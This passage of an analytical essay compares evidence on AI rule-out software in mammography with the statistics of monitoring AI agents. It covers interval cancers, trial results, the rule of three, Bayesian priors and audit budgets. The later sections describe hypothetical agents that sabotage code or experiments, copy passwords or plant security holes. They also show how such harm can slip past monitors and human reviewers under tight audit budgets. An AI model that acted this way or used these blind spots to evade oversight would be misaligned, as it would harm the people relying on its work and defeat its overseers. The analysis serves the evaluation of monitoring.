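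Three experienced radiologists judged that 8 of the 46 (17%) had been obvious and that another 10 (22%) had left subtle signs that would not necessarily justify a recall. Nine had only non-specific signs, and 19 (41%) had no finding at the cancer site that warranted a recall. Doctors had diagnosed 17 of those 19 more than a year after the scan. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 119 interval cancers in Switzerland and found visible signs in 31%.

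These shares depend on how the reviewers work. Moshina and colleagues cite a systematic review of earlier studies, where the share that radiologists had missed through error ranged from 4% to 40%. A reviewer who knows where the tumour grew can also judge a shadow suspicious when a radiologist reading hundreds of ordinary scans would reasonably pass over it.

The Bergen team also ran Transpara on the 46 scans. It rated 19 as low risk, the category that a rule-out system would clear. Only one of the 19 was an obvious miss, and three more had the subtle signs. As a rough illustration, suppose the Norwegian study counted only interval cancers of those two kinds, in the Bergen proportions. About 132 of the 625 cleared interval cancers would remain, and about 709 of all 1,812, so the miss rate at 70% cleared would be 3.6%. This shows how much the miss rate can vary between 1.8% and 9.4%, depending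 on which interval cancers are counted. It is not an estimate for Norway, because the software and type of image differ and the Bergen sample is tiny.

Some misses appear in neither count. Hovda and colleagues note that an overlooked cancer may be found at the next screening round, at a later stage. Their definitions would then count the cancer as detected by the later scan and the earlier scan as correctly cleared. A longer follow-up would catch more of these misses, but it would also include more cancers that had not begun to grow at the time of the earlier scan.

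### Reading the same scans twice in Córdoba

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested how radiologists behave with the software in use, which old scans can't show. Between March 2022 and January 2024, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues applied two reading strategies in parallel to the scans of 31,301 women (*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, 2026). In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every scan without software. In the AI strategy, Transpara cleared every scan it scored from 1 to 7 out of 10, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

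The AI strategy cut the radiologists' reading by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised the share of women recalled from 4.8% to 5.5%. The trial was meant to show that recalls were "noninferior", meaning that any relative increase was smaller than a margin of 5% chosen beforehand. The increase was 14.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.0% to 20.6%, so even the low end of the interval was above the margin. The recall rate was therefore "not noninferior", in the abstract's words. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reported that it was noninferior.

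In the trial, radiologists also read the cleared scans as part of the standard strategy, so some of the software's misses could be counted. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports the numbers.

| | Cancers |
|---|---|
| Found by both strategies | 174 |
| Found only by the AI strategy | 54 |
| Found only by standard reading, on a scan the software cleared | 11 |
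| Found only by standard reading, on a scan the software flagged | 13 |
| Total | 252 |

In Córdoba, the software cleared 19,917 scans, and standard reading found cancer in 11 of them. That is 0.55 per 1,000, or 1 in 1,811, for an NPV of 99.94%. The 11 were 5.6% of the 198 cancers that standard reading found and 4.4% of all 252 cancers. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports a similar rate from ordinary practice, where radiologists found 0.6 cancers per 1,000 scans that Transpara rated low.

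Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis scans, although these made up less than half of the cleared exams. That is roughly 1 cancer in 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis scans and 1 in 5,400 cleared ordinary mammograms. The counts are too small to estimate either rate precisely, but they are a reason to check each type of scan separately.

*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), published by ScreenPoint Medical, the maker of Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with the software to 54 missed without it. The 11 excludes another 13 that radiologists missed on scans the software had flagged. The fair comparison is therefore 24 known cancers missed against 54, which still favours the AI strategy. ScreenPoint also reports that only one of the two radiologists had spotted the cancer in 91% of the cases that the software wrongly cleared, which suggests that most were hard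 to see. The company states that neither US nor European regulators have approved the software for clearing scans without a radiologist.

The rise in detection is evidence for AI support, but it doesn't show that clearing scans is safe, because clearing a scan can't find a cancer. All 54 extra cancers came from flagged scans that radiologists read with the software's help. Clearing saves time, but in Córdoba it led to at least 11 missed cancers. A hospital that cleared no scans and had radiologists read all of them with the software's help might also find most of those 11.

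The true harm to the cleared women could be greater, since the only check on their scans was two radiologists working without software. In Norway, when 70% of scans were cleared, the cleared scans included nearly six interval cancers for every cancer that radiologists had found. According to OncoDaily, the Córdoba trial could not assess interval cancers because of its paired design. Each woman went through both strategies, so a later cancer can't show which would have served her better. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)* confirms that the trial had a single group and no random assignment.

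Follow-up could still show how many of the 19,917 cleared women developed an interval cancer. This would give a fuller count of the cancers in the cleared group, though it would not settle which strategy is better. Such follow-up seems feasible, since two years have now passed since the last scan in the new trial, and Healthcare in Europe's *Trial shows benefits of digital breast tomosynthesis in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in Córdoba that tracked interval cancers among almost 40,000 women.

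The estimate of cancers missed by both strategies, based on their overlap, is about 24 × 54 ÷ 174, or 7, if their errors are independent. But errors tend to coincide because a faint tumour is hard for everyone to detect. At the Norwegian rate of 1.8 per 1,000, about 56 of the 31,301 women would develop an interval cancer. Many of those cancers would have been invisible at screening, and the AI strategy may have caught some early, but 7 still looks far too low to be a safe estimate.

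### What the randomised trial tested

The MASAI trial in Sweden had the strongest design of these studies. It included about 105,900 women, half of whom had AI-supported screening and half the standard reading by two radiologists (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Over the following two years, the AI group had 82 interval cancers (1.55 per 1,000 women) and the standard group had 93 (1.76 per 1,000).

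The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial's margin allowed for up to 20% more interval cancers, so the result passed narrowly. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents it as a 12% reduction, but the trial didn't establish that, because its data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

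None of this tests rule-out, because a person still read every scan. The software only assigned each scan to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers told ecancer that the method still requires at least one human radiologist. MASAI is good evidence that software can replace the second reader on low-risk scans, but not that it can replace both readers, because the remaining radiologist may have caught cancers that the software scored as low risk.

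The trial also shows why interval cancers are a better test than sensitivity. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group (338 of 420 known cancers) and 73.8% in the standard group (262 of 355). The groups were almost the same size and assigned at random, so they should have had about the same number of cancers. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Some would probably have appeared later, perhaps at a worse stage, and some might never have caused illness. Finding any of them raises sensitivity, even if it doesn't help the woman.

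More evidence should come from the same women. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that her team is reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible and will follow the women into the next screening round. The team is also running the software on the standard group's scans, which could show how many interval cancers followed scans the software would have rated low. That is close to what a hospital considering rule-out wants to know. A direct test would have to leave one randomly chosen group's low-risk scans unread.

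### What could serve as a registry for AI agents

Cancer screening programmes can study their misses because a missed tumour usually causes symptoms later. A doctor who doesn't know how the software classified the earlier scan then diagnoses the cancer, and the registry links the diagnosis to that scan. Companies that monitor AI agents have no equivalent process that covers every kind of harm.

Some harmful actions surface by themselves. If an agent deletes a database, the database's users will notice. If it breaks into another company's servers, that company may find the traces and complain. Employees may also see an agent misbehave and report it, and OpenAI has compared its monitor's findings with such reports. These sources are all independent of the monitor, as a registry is independent of the screening software, and each can reveal a transcript that the monitor wrongly cleared.

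Other harms may never produce a symptom. An agent could leave a subtle security hole in a program, copy a password without using it, or quietly weaken an experiment so that it gives the wrong result. The victim of an intrusion may not notice it. Even when damage appears, someone has to link it to an AI agent and then to a particular transcript. This is hard because a faulty program looks much the same whether an agent sabotaged it or an engineer made a mistake. The Shenzhen study lacked such a link, so nobody could count the interval cancers that women there surely developed.

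AI monitoring also has no natural cutoff date for counting misses. BreastScreen Norway can close its count after two years, when the next scan is due, but a security hole could sit in a program for much longer before anyone exploits it.

The result is severe verification bias, in which the harms people discover are a skewed sample of all harms. In an invented example, agents produce 100 harmful transcripts, and people eventually notice the damage from 60 of them but never notice the damage from the other 40.

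| | Damage surfaces | Damage never surfaces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 | 10 | 64 |
| Cleared | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The monitor's true miss rate is 36%, but the company knows only about the 64 transcripts that the monitor flagged and the 6 missed ones whose damage came to light, so it calculates a miss rate of 6 out of 70, or 8.6%. If engineers then use the known misses to improve the monitor until it flags all 60 of the noticeable cases, the calculated rate drops to zero, while the true rate falls only to 30%.

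The correction for verification bias doesn't solve this, because it extrapolates from the cleared cases that someone checked and assumes they resemble the rest. Here the company checks a cleared transcript because its damage was noticeable, unlike the damage from the 30 that remain hidden. A randomised trial would have the same problem. If a company monitored a random half of its agents' sessions, it could compare the two halves only on the harm that surfaced.

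Reading a random sample of cleared transcripts avoids part of the difficulty, because the choice of what to read no longer depends on visible damage. But as with radiologists reading cleared scans, the reviewer may miss what the monitor missed. If an agent sabotages a program with a plausible change, a reviewer can pass it as harmless. In screening, the registry eventually reveals some of the cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, but sabotage that deceives both the monitor and the reviewer may never be discovered.

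## How many cases it takes to show a very low miss rate

Even if a hospital could learn whether cancer was present in every scan, cleared or flagged, it would still need enough cancer cases to judge the software. A program that misses one cancer in ten has about a one-in-eight chance of catching all of the first 20, so catching all 20 is weak evidence of a low miss rate. A hospital needs more cancer cases to demonstrate a smaller miss rate.

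### The rule of three

Let m be the true miss rate. The software catches any one cancer with probability 1 − m. If each cancer is independent of the others, it catches n in a row with probability (1 − m)^n. The higher the miss rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians stop believing in a miss rate once it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the highest believable miss rate solves

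(1 − m)^n = 0.05

The exact answer is m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For an answer that fits in the head, take logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − m) = −2.996. When m is small, ln(1 − m) is very close to −m, so

m ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in 1983 in *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because surgeons may assume an operation is safe if they have not yet seen it go badly wrong. Eypasch and colleagues advise using the rule when there are more than 30 patients. At 30, it gives a maximum risk of 10%, compared with 9.5% from the exact formula.

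The 95% means that if the miss rate were above the bound, a test with no misses would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It is not the probability that the miss rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires some belief about the software from before the test.

Published bounds for the same clean record can also differ. Statistical software usually reports a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* points out that with no events the lower limit is zero and the true rate can't be below it, so the "95%" interval really has 97.5% confidence. Its upper limit is about 3.7 ÷ n, compared with 3 ÷ n for a one-sided 95% bound. All bounds below are one-sided, at 95% confidence.

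### Only dangerous cases count

In these formulas, n is the number of truly dangerous cases. In cancer screening, for example, scans of healthy women don't count toward n because they contain no cancer to miss. A hospital that ran its software on 100,000 of these scans could estimate the false-positive rate very precisely, but it could not estimate the miss rate at all.

Solving the equation for n gives the number of dangerous cases the software must catch without a miss. It takes 59 to show a miss rate of at most 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. In ordinary use, dangerous cases are mixed with harmless ones, so the total number of cases needed is n divided by the prevalence of dangerous cases.

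| Miss rate to show | Dangerous cases, none missed | Total cases if 0.76% are dangerous | If 1 in 1,000 is | If 1 in a million is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 7,800 | 59,000 | 59 million |
| 1% | 299 | 39,000 | 299,000 | 299 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 394,000 | 3 million | 3 billion |

The 0.76% prevalence comes from the mammograms that Bernstein and colleagues studied. These totals are averages, so a hospital could screen 39,000 women and by chance find fewer than 299 cancers. To be 95% sure of finding at least 299, it would need to screen about 43,000.

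A large AI company has enough traffic to reach even the numbers in the last column. Pistillo and colleagues inferred that Anthropic's most-used platform handles 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and at that rate 299 million would take three to six weeks to accumulate. But the company would also have to identify the 299 harmful transcripts among them, including any that its monitor had cleared, and nobody can do that.

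Testers can avoid dividing by prevalence if they collect dangerous cases instead of waiting for them to occur. Pedemonte and colleagues did this with old scans. Their second US dataset had 330 cancers in 1,362 exams, or 24%, while the same number of ordinary screening exams would have included about ten. A company can do the same for an AI monitor by creating dangerous cases. The test then needs 299 cases instead of 299 million, but the resulting bound on the miss rate applies only to dangers like those collected.

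Few collections have enough cases for the bottom row of the table. A perfect score on the 52 dangerous actions that Anthropic used to test auto mode would only have shown a miss rate below 5.6%. The Norwegian study of a million mammograms had 5,977 screen-detected cancers, enough to show a miss rate below 0.1% if the software had missed none. When the software cleared half the scans, it missed 21 of those cancers, or 0.35%, and the upper bound on the miss rate was 0.51%. That bound applies only to cancers that radiologists had found.

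These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every miss. If they recognise only half of the dangerous cases that a monitor clears, finding no misses in 299 cases shows a miss rate of at most about 2%, not 1%.

### What one miss costs

The figure of 299 is the smallest number of dangerous cases that can show a miss rate of 1% or less, and it works only if the software misses none of them. If it misses one, the tester has to add the probability of exactly one miss to the probability of none:

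(1 − m)^n + n × m × (1 − m)^(n − 1) = 0.05

If m is 1%, n is 473 (the usual approximation gives 474). One miss therefore adds 174 dangerous cases to the requirement, which in breast screening means screening about 23,000 more women. Two misses raise the number of dangerous cases needed to 628, and three raise it to 773.

In *First time seeing a rare event*, Cook uses a Bayesian method with a standard neutral starting point to work out how the estimated rate of an event changes when it first occurs. Before the first occurrence, the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of cases. Afterward, it runs from 0.1 ÷ n to 4.7 ÷ n. So after the first miss, the tester knows the rate isn't zero but still knows little about its size, since the top of the interval is 47 times the bottom.

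A tester who plans for 299 cases, sees one miss and then continues to 473 is no longer running a 95% test. Software with a true miss rate of 1% would pass the original test 5% of the time, but it would pass 7.6% of the time with the extension, and more often if the tester kept extending. The tester has to set the number of allowed misses before the test starts.

A test that allows no misses is the shortest possible, but it often fails good software. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, half of what the tester is prepared to accept, the chance of no miss in 299 cases is 0.995^299, or 22%, so the software would fail about four times out of five. Each row of the next table is a test that software with a true miss rate of 1% would pass no more than 5% of the time.

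| Dangerous cases | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | If it is 0.25% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 47% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 67% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% | 79% | 97% |
| 1,940 | 12 | 82% | over 99% | over 99% |

Software needs a true miss rate of around 0.1%, a tenth of the claimed rate, to have a good chance of passing the minimal test. To give software with a miss rate of 0.5% a fair chance of passing, the tester needs about 1,940 dangerous cases, which means screening about 255,000 women. With only 299 cases, a decent product will probably fail, so a failed minimal test is weak evidence against the software.

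### Claims of no missed cancers

Lång and colleagues reported that an early version of the software Transpara could have removed 19% of scans from the radiologists' worklist "without missing a single cancer", but the study had only 68 screen-detected cancers. The upper bounds here are calculated from their counts.

| Scores cleared | Share of scans cleared | Cancers cleared, out of 68 | Miss rate | Upper bound |
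|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 0% | 4.3% |
| 1–2 | 19% | 0 | 0% | 4.3% |
| 1–3 | 28% | 2 | 2.9% | 9.0% |
| 1–4 | 42% | 4 | 5.9% | 13.0% |
| 1–5 | 53% | 7 | 10.3% | 18.5% |

No misses among 68 cancers is compatible with a miss rate of 4.3%, or about one cancer in 23. The paper's table gives a confidence interval for every miss rate except the two zeros, where readers most need one. This omission is common and may come from the formula. The paper's stated method is the Wald interval, whose width depends on the square root of the product of the miss rate and the share of cancers caught. When the observed miss rate is zero, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

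The 2019 feasibility study gives a better-informed guess about the miss rate behind those two zeros. It used the same system and found that clearing exams with scores of 1 and 2 would miss 1% of true-positive exams. Software with a 1% miss rate would miss none of 68 cancers about half the time. The two studies are therefore consistent, and the second looks better only because of the wording "without missing a single cancer".

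A zero also means less when the researchers could choose the threshold after seeing the results. They can get zero misses from any scoring program on a set of old scans by setting the threshold just below the lowest-scoring cancer. With 68 cancers, such a threshold would on average miss 1 in 69 future cancers, or 1.4%. The 4.3% bound still holds, though. The threshold can miss more than a share m of future cancers only if all 68 cancers in the study scored above the lowest-scoring share m of all cancers, and the probability of that is again (1 − m)^68.

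The bound covers only cancers that radiologists found at screening. Lång and colleagues left interval cancers out of the analysis because there were so few, though they mention that none appeared later among the women with scores of 1 or 2. At the Norwegian rate of 1.8 per 1,000 women, the study would have had about 17 interval cancers. Adding those to the 68 found at screening would take several years of follow-up and lower the bound only slightly, to 3.5%.

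Pedemonte and colleagues had more cancers in their study and chose their threshold in a better way, fixing it on separate scans before the test. These are their results at the setting meant to catch 99% of cancers.

| Dataset | Cancers radiologists had found | Cleared by the software | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First US | 95 | 0 | 3.1% |
| Second US | 322 | 0 | 0.9% |
| British | 552 | 2 | 1.1% |

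The 95 out of 95 is the weakest of the three results, although it looks better than the 550 out of 552, because the software could still be missing one in 32 of the cancers that radiologists find in the first US dataset. The miss rate could be slightly higher than that, because the 11,592 exams came from only 3,810 women. Repeated exams of one woman resemble each other, and Pedemonte and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their results look more certain than they are.

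Only the second US dataset shows a miss rate below the intended 1%. The team had fewer years of records for that dataset, so it knew least there about the cancers that radiologists had missed. Counting those cancers can change the result a great deal. The paper's example of a 97% absolute sensitivity would fit three misses among the 101 cancers of all kinds in the first US dataset, which would leave an upper bound of 7.5% on the miss rate.

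Pooling the three datasets gives 2 misses in 969 and an upper bound of 0.65%, but this assumes that the miss rate is the same in all three. The software clearly behaved differently across them, since it cleared more than twice the share of scans in one dataset as in another. A hospital with different scanners has more reason to look at the spread between datasets than at the pooled result.

The paper's summary describes the cancer detection rate as unaffected. The team tested whether that rate fell by less than 0.25 cancers per 1,000 exams, and the workflow passed in all three datasets. If radiologists normally find five cancers per 1,000 exams, a workflow that lost one in 25 of them, or 0.2 per 1,000 exams, could pass such a test, given enough cases.

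### Why testing alone runs out

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered the same problem in aviation, asking how anyone could show that a computer on a passenger aircraft causes fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. AI monitoring also needs a lower miss rate when there are many harmful transcripts. If a company's agents produced 50 to 100 a week, as in the earlier illustration, a monitor that missed 1% would let through 26 to 52 a year.

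Littlewood and Strigini start with an observer who knows only that the software has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their model of ignorance, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀ ÷ (t + t₀), which is one half when t equals t₀. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure, which takes about 114,000 years.

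Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from testing a military-style command and control system. To reach an average of 289 units of running time between failures, the testers had to run the system for 22 times that long, and to reach an average of 1,054, they had to run it for 70 times that long. The faults that cause the most failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

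A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the software again for a long time. Strictly, the count starts again after every change. This is a serious problem for rule-out software because it changes often. Lång and colleagues tested version 1.4.0 of Transpara and reported in the same paper that the product had already reached version 1.6.0. Their 4.3% bound applies to the new version only if there is good reason to think that the update made nothing worse.

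*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND, applied the clean-record formula to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

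That figure is close to the 299 million transcripts in the earlier table because in both cases the tester has to show that something happens no more than about once in 100 million trials. If one transcript in a million is harmful and the monitor misses 1% of those, one transcript in 100 million is a missed harm. Road deaths occur at about the same rate per mile.

Ruling out a high rate also takes far fewer cases than measuring a low one. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a fatality rate to within 20% of its true value would require about 96 deaths, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the count. At the human rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years, to record that many deaths. A safer car would need even longer because deaths would be rarer. Likewise, measuring a 1% miss rate to within 20% of its true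 value takes 96 misses, and therefore about 9,600 dangerous cases.

Every mile is a trial for a car, while only dangerous cases count as trials for a monitor. This gives monitors an advantage, because a company can make dangerous transcripts instead of waiting for them. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a measure called the probability of failure on demand, which suits equipment such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system that has nothing to do until the reactor is in trouble. It corresponds exactly to the miss rate, with dangerous cases as the demands. Engineers can likewise simulate demands on a shutdown system far more often than real emergencies would occur.

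British nuclear guidelines at the time barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Showing a failure rate that low would take about 30,000 demands without a failure. Plant designers who needed more safety had to add separate protection rather than claim better software. Littlewood and Strigini favour adding separate protection where possible, because it lowers the reliability that assessors must demonstrate for the software.

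In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. They reject the view, sometimes drawn from their earlier argument, that the limit is a fixed number, and cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible in the meantime. They add that once a test is long enough, its length matters less than whether the simulation is faithful and whether the test can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. AI companies are probably in this position already. They can generate 3,000 harmful transcripts without much trouble, but it is harder to show that real harmful transcripts would look like them.

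### What evidence from before the test can add

The calculations so far assume that nothing is known about the software beyond its test results, but people usually know something more. Bayesian statistics can use that knowledge. The tester assigns a probability to each possible miss rate before the test (the prior), then updates those probabilities with the results. With enough prior evidence that the miss rate is low, the test can need far fewer cases.

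Zhao, Robu, Strigini and colleagues (2020) reworked the RAND calculation in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. They ask the assessor only for a goal and a level of confidence that the system meets it. Of all the priors that fit this answer, they use the one least favourable to the system. They don't ask for a complete prior because people tend to choose one for mathematical convenience, which introduces assumptions they can't defend.

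For a clean record, the least favourable prior allows just two possibilities. Either the miss rate is exactly at the goal g, or it is just above the bound b that the test is meant to establish. If the assessor's starting confidence in the goal is θ, then after n dangerous cases without a miss the confidence that the rate is below b is

θ(1 − g)^n ÷ [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Zhao and colleagues considered a car designed to be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who started out 90% confident that the car met this goal would need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it was at least as safe as a human driver, compared with Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million. An assessor who started out only 10% confident would need 476 million. The next table applies the same formula to a monitor or a rule-out program, with a goal of a 0.01% miss rate and a bound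 of 1%.

| Starting confidence that the miss rate is 0.01% or lower | Dangerous cases without a miss needed for 95% confidence that it is below 1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 517 |
| 50% | 296 |
| 90% | 76 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts at even odds needs almost exactly the standard 299 cases, while one who starts at 95% needs none, because they already hold the belief the test was supposed to justify. Between those points, the stronger the prior belief, the fewer cases the assessor needs and the more the conclusion depends on that belief.

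Conclusions reached this way are also fragile. The assessor who started at 90% confidence would have reached 95% after 76 clean cases. If one of the 76 is a miss, the two-possibility calculation lowers the confidence to 16%, because a miss is 100 times more likely at a rate of 1% than at a rate of 0.01%. A less ambitious goal makes the conclusion less fragile but the test longer. If the assessor starts out 90% confident only that the miss rate is 0.5% or lower, the test needs 149 clean cases to reach 95%.

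Some statisticians go further and argue that zero-miss results should always be combined with real prior knowledge. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice. For Lång's 68 cancers with no misses, two standard "ignorant" priors, the uniform and the Jeffreys, give expected miss rates of 1.4% and 0.7%. The paper also warns that a cautious upper bound can backfire when used in a later decision. A hospital that used the 4.3% upper bound as the expected miss rate when comparing costs would be planning for something close to the worst case, and might turn down software that was better than its current practice. In the paper's words, "It is better to be candid than conservative". That advice is sound, but only for a hospital that already has relevant prior knowledge.

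Littlewood and Strigini argue that a strong prior needs a scientific foundation and that the usual sources are inadequate. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the software, which may not match the real world. Two independently written programs still tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so a second program adds less protection than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Engineers can build a margin into a bridge or engine by testing it under heavier loads than it will ever carry, but software has no obvious equivalent of load. It can handle one input correctly and fail on another that looks almost the same.

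Zhao and colleagues suggest a better basis for a strong prior. Many self-driving cars have a separate safety system that does something simple, such as stopping the car, without relying on machine learning. Engineers can check such a system by conventional methods, and if it protects the whole car, the results can support that prior.

Mammography software and language-model monitors have no simple core of that kind, because the part that has to work is the learned model itself. Knowing how the model fails would help, but that knowledge is also scarce. Three radiologists reviewed the seven cancers to which Lång's software had given low scores and judged six of them clearly visible. The team could not explain why the software had missed them. An assessor who can't explain why software misses an obvious tumour has little basis for being 90% confident that it misses only one in 10,000.

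The remaining option is to use the developer's record. Suppose a company has built ten monitors and all ten met the 0.01% goal. For an observer who begins with no opinion about the company's methods, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that the next monitor also meets the goal, after n successes, as (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Here that is 11 ÷ 12, or 92%, which would be enough to cut the next test from 299 dangerous cases to fewer than 76, provided the new monitor and the agents it watches are much like the old ones. But the company would first have to know that the earlier monitors had met the goal, and showing that by testing would have taken about 30,000 dangerous cases for each.

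## How to spend a limited audit budget

Whatever evidence a company gathers about its monitors, people eventually have to read and judge cases. Few people can do this work, and AI agents produce far more records than these reviewers can read. The audit budget is the number of cases they can review in a given time.

An audit team can spend its budget on the cases the monitor rates most suspicious, which catches harm, or on a random sample of the cleared cases, which measures how much the monitor misses. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a week, one of them harmful, and its staff can review 1,000. If they review actions at random, they will find a harmful one about once every 19 years. If they review the 1,000 most suspicious, they will find far more, but they won't know how many the monitor missed, just as the hospital knew about its 72 flagged cancers but not the 8 it had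 cleared.

### How the budget sets the miss rate

Flagged cases consist of dangerous cases that the monitor caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

share flagged = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

If one action in a million is harmful, the first term is at most 0.0001%, so the share flagged is almost exactly the false-positive rate. Even in the earlier example of 10,000 scans, the share flagged was 40% and the false-positive rate was 39.6%. A team that can read only 1,000 actions in a million therefore has to run its monitor at a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, however good the monitor is. That rate determines the threshold, which determines how many harmful actions the monitor misses.

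To see how many, suppose the monitor gives every action a suspicion score. The scores of harmless actions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful actions follow the same curve moved up by three standard deviations, so their mean is 3. If the team reviews everything above a threshold t, then

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

sensitivity = 1 − Φ(t − 3)

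where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. To flag only 0.1% of actions, the team must set t at 3.09. That is slightly above the average score of a harmful action, so more than half of the harmful actions fall below it.

| Share flagged | Reviews per million actions | Threshold | Harmful actions caught | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 1.28 | 96% | 4% |
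| 1% | 10,000 | 2.33 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.09 | 46% | 54% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 3.72 | 24% | 76% |

All four rows describe the same monitor. Its developer could summarise it by the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 98% here. The figure is correct, but it averages sensitivity over every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%, and this team only has enough reviewers to work in the lowest thousandth of that range. A buyer with a fixed number of reviewers should ask for the monitor's sensitivity when it flags only the share of actions they can read.

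Hiring ten times as many reviewers would raise the catch rate from 46% to 75%. Improving the monitor until its two score distributions were four standard deviations apart would raise the rate from 46% to 82% with the same 1,000 reviews, although the area under the ROC curve would rise only from 98.3% to 99.8%.

A separation of three is close to that of at least one real system. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a check in which Claude rates each conversation for signs of harm just after replying. On one recent model, the check found 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The invented monitor catches 75% at that rate. If the real scores also followed normal curves, a team that could read only 0.1% of conversations would see about half of the harmful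 ones instead of 78%. For conversations the company considers high priority, the published figure is 94%. Both published figures are measured against another classifier, so harmful conversations that neither system recognised don't count as misses.

Real scores are unlikely to follow normal curves far out in the tail, where a small budget puts the threshold. A language model that rates suspicion from 1 to 10 may give the top rating to more actions than people can read, so the team has to choose among them another way. The exact percentages depend on the curves, but for any monitor that ranks cases by a score, a smaller budget means a higher threshold and more misses.

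### What random audits can show

If the team moves 100 of its 1,000 weekly reviews to randomly chosen cleared actions, 900 remain for the most suspicious actions. The threshold for review then rises from 3.09 to 3.12, and the share of harmful actions caught falls from 46.4% to 45.2%. With one harmful action a week, that means one extra miss in about a year and a half.

The loss is small because the team gives up its least productive reviews. The 100 highest-scoring actions contain 24% of the harmful ones, while the 100 just above the old threshold contain about 1%.

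How much the team learns from random audits depends on how common misses are. Suppose it reads 5,200 random cleared actions over a year and finds nothing harmful. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the false omission rate is 3 ÷ 5,200, or 0.058%. The monitor clears almost a million actions a week, so up to about 580 of those a week could still be harmful. By reading suspicious actions, the team catches roughly one harmful action every two weeks. If the team had no other information about how many harmful actions there were, a year of clean audits would be compatible with a miss rate of 99.9%.

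The audits are still useful for finding common faults. If the monitor missed a kind of misbehaviour that occurred in one in 1,000 cleared actions, the team would have a better than 99% chance of reading at least one example within the year. Random audits can therefore rule out that kind of failure on a limited budget.

Ruling out rare misses by auditing random cleared actions is close to impossible. Suppose a team knows that one action in a million is harmful and wants to show that the monitor misses at most 10% of them. That means showing that at most one cleared action in 10 million is harmful, which takes 30 million audits without finding a miss. At five minutes each, the audits would take 2.5 million hours, or about 1,250 person-years. At 100 audits a week, they would take about 5,800 years. Reviewers also fail to recognise some harmful actions, so the number of audits needed is even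 higher.

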